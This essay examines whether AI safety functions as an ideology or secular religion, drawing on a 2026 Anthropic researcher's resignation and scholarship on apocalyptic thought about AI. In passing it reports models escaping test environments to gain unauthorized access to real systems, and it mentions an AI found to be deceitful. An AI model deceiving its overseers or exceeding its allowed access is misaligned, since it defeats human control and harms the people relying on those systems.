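# Is "AI safety" an ideology or a secular religion? The critique and the evidence

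## What is AI safety accused of?

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. In practice, the name often covers only catastrophic harm from advanced systems, such as ones that escape human control. Critics on the left, on the right and in religious studies argue that talk of AI safety works like a faith or an ideology. They say it gives the speakers purpose and power but does little for the people AI already harms. Defenders answer that researchers can state, measure and reduce the risks, even if the talk sounds religious or ideological. The argument was mostly among specialists until September 2026, when a resignation brought it to the general public.

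On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make that decision alone. A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger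 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe.

More senior people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes this partly to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centers that spring. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the view count is evidence about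 the audience, not the risk. There had also been recent incidents. Huamani (2026) recalls in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Then Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the need to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with him. In *Pacing the frontier*, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) found their agreement remarkable because the two men agree on so little.

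Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many observers took it for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On the right, The Daily Wire (2026) mocked Coxon as a random man whom television had turned into an expert overnight. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) wrote of "worshippers of machines" and repeated a point from friends in the climate movement that nobody needs to wonder whether AI might wreck the world, because its data centers are already burning natural gas on a vast scale. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*) that the industry itself had imposed the extinction story and taught everyone else to respond with awe.

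These complaints are separate, since a person with no standing can still be right and an honest warning can still draw attention away from a gas plant in Texas. Polls suggest that the public also held more than one view at once. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Before the resignation, the worry was widespread but a low priority for most voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey from May and June in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether concern rose.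 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to the trend. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

### The vocabulary

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and stay within the limits that people intend. AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, mostly from systems already in use. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but machines keep them powerless forever.

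Much of the field's early staff and money came from people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, which overlap. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how a given sum of money or a career can do the most good. Many of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe ranks near the top. Longtermism is the moral view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now, chiefly because so many more people may live then. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays on how to reason well under uncertainty. The journalist James Ball (2025) noted in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky was among the first to take superintelligence seriously and helped introduce the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first funder. Yudkowsky, a leading voice of alarm about AI, therefore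 helped launch one of the companies that now build it.

Even the names of the fields are disputed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object that reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing algorithm isn't a safety issue for the people it targets. They find "ethics" no better as a label for the other camp, because longtermism is also a position in moral philosophy. "Misalignment" can also be a euphemism when software has made someone lose a job or a loan.

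### Which harms count as safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) develop this complaint about words into an argument about the field. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they actually apply the word. They argue that the manifest concept of AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, while the operative concept is often much narrower and covers mainly catastrophic harm from future systems.

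Their evidence is a series of definitions and mission statements. The Wikipedia entry on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. In a 2021 research agenda, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as making machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. The stated reason for founding the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field discuss their work, was that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. Research on algorithmic bias or surveillance is plainly safety research under the broad concept, but people in the field often treat it as marginal or as a separate subject.

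Such evidence shows how researchers describe their field better than it shows what they do each day. Harding and Kirk-Giannini in effect concede this when they observe that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The narrow concept affects which work counts as safety research. Two teams can run nearly the same experiment, and only the team that links its result to future, more capable systems gets to use the label.

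A good deal of the quarrel depends on which concept is in play. Suppose a critic complains that AI safety neglects people whom hiring software has wrongly turned down. On the broad concept this accuses the field of failing at its own stated aim. On the narrow one it is like blaming a fire brigade for burglaries, and the critic has to show something more, for instance that the fire brigade has taken the police budget. Defenders can exploit the ambiguity by citing a better filter for abusive text as proof that safety research works, and then asking for money to prevent extinction. Critics can exploit it as well, if they find the extinction scenario absurd and dismiss the filter along with it. The word also decides who gets a hearing. When a legislature invites experts on AI safety, the narrow concept brings it people who study runaway machines and leaves at home people who study welfare algorithms.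 Nor can the first group claim to speak for computer science at large. When a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, existential threat was not the typical answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad concept in practice. They argue mainly that a community that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent will prevent more harm than one that decides in advance to focus on a single kind of harm. They also worry that the narrow concept lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They reply to the objection that work on catastrophe would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it proved the better way to reduce harm, though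 they suspect it would not.

The argument is nearly true by definition if the community can rank the harms, but that is a large assumption. Comparing a discriminatory hiring tool with a chance of extinction requires an estimate of that chance, and this is where the two sides disagree most. Even under the broad concept, a person who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten would rank catastrophe first, while a person who thinks the chance negligible would not fund the work at all. The broad concept therefore does not settle the priorities, though it does keep them from being decided in advance by a label.

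Some complaints fall outside even the broad concept of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that questions of power, legitimacy and justice do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Coxon's objection to private companies deciding alone whether to build superintelligence, for example, would apply even if their safety research were excellent.

### Four claims

Critics usually make several charges at once. Bristow and colleagues collected many of them from the dispute that began after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a call that over 30,000 people signed. Critics called the concern about catastrophe pseudo-religious and "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a product by exaggerating its powers. They traced the concern to TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's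 acronym for seven overlapping movements that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. They also said the concern had hijacked the conversation, diverted money from work on present harms and helped companies recruit. Bristow and colleagues warn that the two camps in this dispute are stereotypes, and that members of both tend to think technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously.

Critics make four claims about AI safety. The resemblance claim is that it has the form of a religion, with an apocalypse, a possible paradise and a small group who saw it coming. The ideology claim is that AI safety talk serves the power of those who build AI. "Ideology" here has its critical sense of a distorted set of beliefs that helps sustain someone's power. The displacement claim is that attention to catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms. The insincerity claim, which applies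 only to the companies, is that their safety language does not constrain what they do.

Any one of these accusations can be true while the others are false. A retired programmer who is sure that the end is near, meets fellow believers every week and gives away his savings strongly resembles a religious believer, but no company gains by it and no research grant moves. A foundation with a fixed budget, a skeptical director and no ties to the industry might shift a million dollars from audits of hiring software to tests of whether chatbots help people make bioweapons. Only the accusation of displacement would apply. A company might promise, in flat legal language, to let outsiders test every model before release, and then skip the tests when a rival is about to launch. If nobody had believed the promise, it was insincere but did not sustain anyone's power.

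Sincere ideology is harder to picture, but Coxon gave something close to an example. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he said helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, honest employees hold an exaggerated belief that keeps their employer in the race.

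Coxon's case also shows the difference between two meanings of "insincere": not believing what you say and not keeping your promises. He insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. This is fair evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that either company will keep a promise, because people who sincerely fear a technology may still break their word under competitive pressure.

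None of the four claims is that the risk is unreal. A warning could sound religious, serve the interests of the people who issue it, crowd out other causes and fail to restrain any company, and still be correct. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers answer the TESCREAL charge this way, arguing that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else advocates of prevention believe.

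Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Quotations that suggest a resemblance to religion are easy to find. In the essay that Reece excerpted, Amodei promises cures for most major diseases and "a world of abundance", then turns to serious dangers, so a reader looking for parallels to heaven and hell can find both in a few lines. A fair test would define the marks of a religion in advance and apply them to other movements too, such as environmentalism or nuclear disarmament. If all the movements meet the definition, we learn little about AI safety in particular.

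The charge that AI safety is an ideology makes two claims, that its beliefs are useful to companies and that they are distorted. Critics tend to prove only the first, which is fairly easy to do. But a belief can be both useful to a company and true. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. To prove distortion, critics would have to show, for example, that people hold the beliefs more firmly than the evidence allows, or that people with a financial stake hold them when comparable experts without one do not.

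The obvious way to test whether extinction warnings displace attention to present harms is to count papers, grants, news stories and laws over time. But even if work on discrimination fell after a wave of extinction stories, it might have shrunk anyway, so experiments are valuable here. Researchers can show some people a warning of catastrophe and others something neutral, then ask both groups about present harms. The Quinnipiac University Poll offers only a hint. In the same month that extinction stories filled the news, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, and 33% were more worried about the agents.

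The insincerity claim is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because companies make promises on particular dates and later keep or break them. The informative promises are those that require a company to give something up. In September, Altman answered Amodei by committing OpenAI to independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Outsiders can find out whether the evaluators get that access, what they may publish, and whether OpenAI ever delays a profitable model because they object.

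## What is religious about the way people talk about superintelligence?

Scholars worked out the comparison between AI and religion in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly from books by people who looked forward to superintelligent machines and worried little about controlling them. Their work is more careful than most of what critics have written since Coxon's resignation, but it was about a different group of people.

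### Technology as a religious project

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and religion are linked, contrary to the common view that they are naturally opposed. He dated the link to the ninth century, when Christians in Europe began to connect the "useful arts" with redemption. Before then, he wrote in a line quoted in Emily Gorcenski's *Making God*, technology "had nothing whatsoever to do with transcendence". According to the Kirkus Reviews review of his book, Noble found two early motives for the change, the belief that the apocalypse was near and the belief that new knowledge would help recover what humanity had lost in Eden.

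Noble traced these hopes through a thousand years, up to atomic weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. He titled his chapter on AI "The Immortal Mind". The Publishers Weekly review of his book, *The Religion of Technology*, quotes his remark that AI's advocates "wax eloquent about the possibilities of machine-based immortality and resurrection".

*Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, published by Metanexus, suggests that religion may have served to justify technology rather than motivate it, as Noble claims. On this account, people wanted better tools anyway, but in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved, or their neighbors might suspect them of worldliness or even magic. Pious quotations can't settle the matter, because inventors would write the same things whether religion was their motive or their excuse. If Noble is right, rocketry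 and genetics also share AI's religious origins, so his history doesn't explain what is distinctive about AI.

### Geraci's three elements

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific comparison, with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. He found three elements in it: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. The ancient writers, whose books include 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and Revelation, lived under Greek and Roman rule. They believed that evil had the upper hand, that God would soon defeat it, and that he had planned all this.

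Geraci found the same elements in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men expected a "singularity", when machine intelligence would very rapidly overtake human intelligence, and "uploading", or copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. His scheme is easiest to judge by applying it to particular passages, including some by people he did not study.

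**Alienation.** 1 Enoch contains the lament "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail". Moravec complained about human biology, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. In a 1988 passage quoted in Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying. Eliezer Yudkowsky was angrier in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996: "I have had it with this planet. I have had it with mortality." His complaint fits Geraci's scheme at least as well as Moravec's does.

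Alienation in Geraci's sense is more than disliking disease, since the apocalyptic believer sees the whole world as evil's territory. Sam Altman does not fit this description well. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he mentions that people still die of disease, but he is mostly cheerful about the present. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) looks forward to "the defeat of most diseases" and an escape from poverty for billions of people, in a passage that *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* reproduces. Public health officials want these things too, so wanting them does not by itself show alienation.

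**A new world.** Moravec predicted first a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and then an immortal existence in cyberspace. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares such two-stage visions to the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth, followed by the New Jerusalem. Kurzweil thought intelligence would spread through space until even "dumb" matter became "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity would be good and that people ought to help bring it about. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman expected achievements such as a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" to eventually become commonplace.

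Of the three elements, this is the one most of them share. But an ancient believer could count on the new world because God had decided on it. Kurzweil comes close to that certainty with his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which he thinks makes exponential progress inevitable. Amodei does not, since he writes "if all of this really does happen" and adds that everyone will have to do their part. His new world also has elections and hospitals, so it is more like a greatly improved version of this one.

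Amodei had anticipated the comparison. In the same essay, he called it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms" and complained about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. A critic could reply that the essay's title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone, but Amodei was clearly aware of the temptation to talk about AI in religious terms.

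**Transformed bodies.** Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". He and Moravec held that a person is a pattern in the brain, so a good enough copy would be that person. On this view, a powerful enough computer could bring back the dead by simulating them. Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include "perfect health, immortality", according to *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, the political scientist Henry Farrell's 2026 review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*. Altman once suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants".

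The hope in the newer essays is more modest. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan. He also says that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but leaves it out because it probably lies beyond the five to ten years he is writing about. Living to 150 in an ordinary body would be a result of excellent medical care, not resurrection in Paul's sense.

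The parallel with apocalyptic religion is imperfect even for the writers Geraci studied. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci points out that most apocalyptic believers objected only to sinful bodies and expected better ones, while Moravec expected people to eventually do without bodies. Other writers he studied disagreed about uploading. Kevin Warwick thought people would add computers to their brains and stay in their bodies, and David Levy was vague on the subject.

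The sources of authority also differ. Strictly speaking, an apocalypse is a text that reports a divine revelation. Kurzweil and Moravec claimed no revelation. They pointed to actual technical achievements, as Geraci acknowledges in *Engineering Prophecies*.

For comparison, Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, which Mabel Barltrop and three followers founded in England after the First World War. Barltrop's followers believed that she was the daughter of God and that her breath on a square of linen could turn tap water into a cure. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012. She believed that the Garden of Eden was in Bedford, and she expected to live there forever with Jesus and some seventy dead members, who she thought were waiting on Uranus. Kurzweil's beliefs are very different, but he described his own work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion,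 so he would not have been shocked by Geraci's religious reading of it.

Geraci also claims that Western authors took these ideas from the Christian culture around them. His evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites when factories brought in their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". He argues that religion there helped people welcome robots into ordinary life without promising escape from the body. This is suggestive, but Japan and America differ in so many ways that comparing the two can't isolate the effect of religion. Syed Mustafa Ali has objected that Geraci's account leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

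### From uploading to alignment

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted machines to surpass us, whereas a typical alignment researcher is trying to keep machines from deceiving people or escaping human control. Critics often apply Geraci's conclusions to both groups as if they were one, but they would need to argue that those conclusions also hold for alignment researchers.

According to Farrell's review, first published in Lawfare, Becker's book treats hope and fear about superintelligence as parts of one loosely shared vision. People hope to use AI to turn stars and galaxies into resources, and fear that they will become the resources themselves. The best argument for this view is Yudkowsky's career. He began by wanting to hasten the singularity, and he now says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. The view seems right about him, since he changed his mind about the danger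 without giving up on immortality. But it helps much less in understanding a programmer who took up alignment in 2023 after watching a chatbot lie and has never read Moravec.

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) instead bases its argument on the structure of the story people tell about AI. Thelot finds six stages in most predictions of a catastrophe followed by a utopia: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a supernatural rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies and minds, technologists promise to free them, mass unemployment follows, and a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone. Then an AI researcher solves the alignment problem, and humanity enters an age of abundance.

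Thelot gets this neat fit by combining two groups. The promise of liberation and the final utopia come mostly from optimists, while the threat of extinction comes from the people Thelot calls doomers. Thelot also changes the meaning of the prophecy, from a warning of cataclysm in the general pattern to good news about technology in the AI version. The "supernatural" rescue can also be secular. Thelot's example is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, so astronomers who track asteroids would fit the pattern too.

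Geraci's later writing suggests a stricter test. He says that Hollywood films about the end of the world are "eschatological", meaning that they concern the end times, but not properly apocalyptic, because no better world follows. Apocalyptic believers are optimists who endure the crisis because it leads to their redemption. By that standard, Hubinger's warning that AI might kill everyone is not apocalyptic, because nobody is redeemed in that outcome. He also doesn't treat it as fated, since his job is to prevent it. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise, but people who work on alignment believe nearly the opposite.

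*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks said the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. Marks said they keep building it because of competitive pressure, a secular explanation that an economist could also give for overfishing.

The extension might still hold if alignment researchers also expect paradise if they succeed, as some clearly do. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents alignment as the AI community's answer to its own apprehension, an "elegant solution" that would make the dream safe to pursue. If researchers see it that way, then alignment is a necessary step toward Amodei's better world, and Geraci's second element applies to them after all. Surveying alignment researchers on whether they expect AI to end death, and whether this was why they took the job, would do more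 to settle this than collecting more quotations.

### Language and ritual inside the companies

The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, gives the fullest account of ritual inside an AI company. Hao describes a gathering of senior staff at which Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy. He said it represented an AI that OpenAI had thought was aligned and then found to be deceitful. Hao and Charlie Warzel had already reported the burning in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, citing two people familiar with the event. They also reported that Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party.

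The effigy is the best evidence for ritual, because burning it was a deliberate ceremony with a stated meaning and its subject was alignment, but it happened on only one evening. The chant could be devotion or ordinary corporate team-building. Hao's other evidence is weaker. She reports that Sutskever talked of building a bunker before OpenAI released AGI, which could be a practical precaution or a dark joke. She also quotes a researcher who said that Sutskever and others believed AGI would bring about a rapture, but this is a colleague's description of other people's beliefs. All of this evidence concerns one company, and most of it concerns Sutskever, who left in 2024.

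Other examples are anecdotes, and some of them count against the comparison with religion. TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) reproduces part of an essay by an AI company employee who prays, so far without a clear answer, and who writes that "the work is what made the search urgent". This person is looking for the traditional God, not treating AI as one. Mark Zuckerberg said of people in the industry that "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something", but he was talking about competitors, on a podcast where he was promoting his own company's AI. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". That is good evidence of how people in these circles talk outside work, but such talk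 is not a religious rite.

### Later versions of the claim

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski brought the comparison to a wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. He asked listeners to imagine visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming in two years. A listener can take the "inside view" and examine the argument, or take the "outside view" and notice the robes. Before taking the outside view himself, Cegłowski gave a series of arguments against the superintelligence scenario, for example that complex minds would probably have complex motives and so would not devote themselves to making paper clips.

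Under the heading "Religion 2.0", he said that believers in superintelligence imagine building "an entity that is functionally identical with God" instead of starting from God, which he thought lets even committed atheists have the comforts of faith. As he described the belief, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, it is either benevolent or the Devil, the fate of the world depends on acting now, and the believers need money. He listed four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal: tiny medical machines could keep the body young, a scan could move the brain into a computer, an AI could reconstruct the dead from other people's memories, or, if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it could restore us from a backup.

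Cegłowski's list of immortalities supports Geraci's third element, though again mainly for people who hope to upload their minds. His comparison of superintelligence to God is less close, because worshippers don't usually expect to create their god or to be at fault if it turns out evil. His description of AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers" is out of date. He called it that because nobody could test it by experiment with the technology of 2016. Researchers now routinely run such experiments on existing models, and some of those models have broken out of their test environments.

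Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in his book *Tech Agnostic* that technology as a whole has become a religion. In a summary for Nautilus, he calls it "the most dominant faith of our time". Some of his examples are explicitly religious. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes how Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and announced in 2023 that he was restarting it with a "couple thousand people". Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who said of the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing."

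Neither man works on AI safety. Epstein's example from closer to the field is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum. In it, a future superintelligence that wanted to exist as soon as possible might punish everyone who had heard of it and not helped to build it. Epstein calls this "AI hell", and it does resemble hell. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", so it frightened some people, at least for a while. Epstein also ranks the Basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than Levandowski's church, but he names nobody who lives by it.

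He attributes all this to the fear of death. People cannot control how long they live, so they tell themselves stories in which some greater power can. That would account for Kurzweil, who has taken hundreds of pills a day to try to live longer. It accounts less well for researchers who have concluded that their own field may kill them, because that belief is not comforting.

Émile Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. Torres has said that it filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s, they joined some of the movement's best-known figures in writing about AI and humanity's future. They now call themself an "ardent apostate" and describe TESCREAL as a "secular religion". They told Religion News Service that it promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in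 the literal heavens", meaning colonies in space. They compare the singularity to the Rapture, an AI catastrophe to the final judgment, and the freezing of bodies for later revival to the resurrection. Torres's history helps them notice parallels that an outsider might miss. It may also lead them to assume that others came to the movement for the same reasons, and Brennan finds their account of transhumanists condescending.

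Writers with different politics have since reached similar conclusions. Eric Sammons's *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (2026), published in the Catholic *Crisis Magazine*, calls the movement an "ape of Catholicism". Sam Kahn's *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (2026) treats Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as a religious vision rather than an economic forecast. Even people Torres would count as members use the charge against each other. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate in 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

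Torres calls the dispute between those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it a "clash of eschatologies". Torres argues that both sides want humanity to colonize space and build a vast civilization there, and disagree mainly about when society will be ready for superintelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Brennan grants that the two sides have a family resemblance, but objects that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make everyone immortal and end scarcity. If Brennan is right about Andreessen, Torres's phrase describes only the safety side, because expecting AI to matter about as much as the internet is not an eschatology.

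## Does the resemblance to religion count against the risk?

Critics usually offer the resemblance as a reason to distrust the warnings. Whether it is one depends partly on what they mean by "religion".

Some definitions of religion go by content. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it as belief in spiritual beings. By that definition AI safety is not a religion, because a superintelligent machine would be a physical object, however godlike it seemed. But definitions of this kind fit some forms of Buddhism badly, since gods matter little in them. Many scholars therefore define religion by function, as whatever gives people meaning, binds them into a community and tells them what matters most. AI safety does that for some of its members. So does nationalism, and so does environmentalism for people who build their diet, career and friendships around it. A functional definition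 therefore covers many movements, including some that are right about the facts.

American judges have to define religion because the Constitution treats it differently from other beliefs. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, the legal scholar Isaac Barnes May uses their definitions to argue that effective altruism and rationalism are legally religious. But those definitions differ. In *United States v. Seeger*, which concerned conscientious objectors, the Supreme Court counted as religious any belief that filled the place of a traditional God. A few years later, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, it let Amish parents keep their children out of public school, but remarked that the Constitution's religion clauses would not have covered Henry David Thoreau's rejection of society, because it was philosophical and personal.

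May relies mainly on a test that Judge Arlin Adams proposed in a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation. Adams asked whether a belief system deals with ultimate concerns, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as ceremonies or clergy. May thinks effective altruists meet the test, though he admits the outward signs are the hardest part. They have no clergy, and his best example of a ritual is their pledge to give away 10% of their income, the same share as a tithe.

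May's evidence on ultimate concerns is mostly the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer program run from outside it. A researcher can test whether a chatbot lies about its instructions without having an opinion on that hypothesis. So May's argument, if it works, applies to a movement that supplied many of the field's people and not to the research itself. American courts decide whether a belief is religious without deciding whether it is true, so even a ruling in his favor would not be evidence against the risk.

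May bases his policy conclusion on John Rawls's notion of public reason, according to which citizens should justify laws to one another with reasons they can share. He argues that governments should listen to believers in superintelligence as they listen to Quakers about war, knowing the speakers' premises but feeling no duty to accept them. He compares Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to the evangelist Billy Graham, who in 1951 predicted the end of the world within two years. This is a good argument for telling podcast listeners who Kokotajlo's friends are, but a weaker one for discounting a result that outsiders can check, as a general could check a Quaker physicist's measurement of radioactive fallout by reading the same Geiger counter.

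### Van Geuns on "secular religion"

Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks that critics use the phrase "secular religion" badly. In her August 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame, she says that Torres uses it to accuse people of counterfeit secularity, meaning that they claim to follow logic and science but are in the grip of something that acts like a religion. Scholars of religion soon learn, she writes, that a commitment to rescuing dupes usually hides more than it reveals. She calls the phrase "not a gotcha but a guidepost", because investigators can use it to find where people are pinning their hopes for a better future and start looking there.

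Her example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to take over religion's job of guiding people in politics and in sex. Van Geuns calls this a handover and finds another in what AI executives write. Altman thanks our parents and grandparents for building the "scaffolding" of human progress. On her reading, the intelligence that used to belong to whole societies becomes training data, and then part of models that companies rent out by subscription. Her comparison with religion leads to a question about ownership, which one can investigate without first deciding whether Altman is a believer.

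She also disagrees with Gebru and Torres, who trace the movements behind AGI to eugenics and expect similar horrors to follow. She answers that eugenics was normal science in the early twentieth century, so it has too many descendants to discredit any one of them. Statistics, for example, developed alongside eugenics, and people don't distrust it for that reason. However, her essay is mostly about promises made by Altman, Amodei and Andreessen, with little about the warnings. It gives no reason to think the danger is larger or smaller than it seemed before.

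### Where the ideas came from

Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory because of its resemblance to Genesis. Astronomers came to accept the Big Bang anyway, especially after 1965, when they identified the faint radiation it had left behind.

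The history of ideas can still be useful if one keeps it separate from the question of truth. Thomas Moynihan tries to do this in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He is a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is hardly neutral, but he grants more of the resemblance than most defenders would. He points out that late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham frightened themselves with the thought of a God who had unlimited power and need not act as we would expect. They distinguished how God has chosen to act from everything God could do, and Moynihan compares this to the present distinction between an aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one. He also observes that opponents of climate science accuse climate scientists of having a secular religion, and that conservatives say the same of "woke" politics. Because people make the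 accusation so freely, it is weak evidence about any one target.

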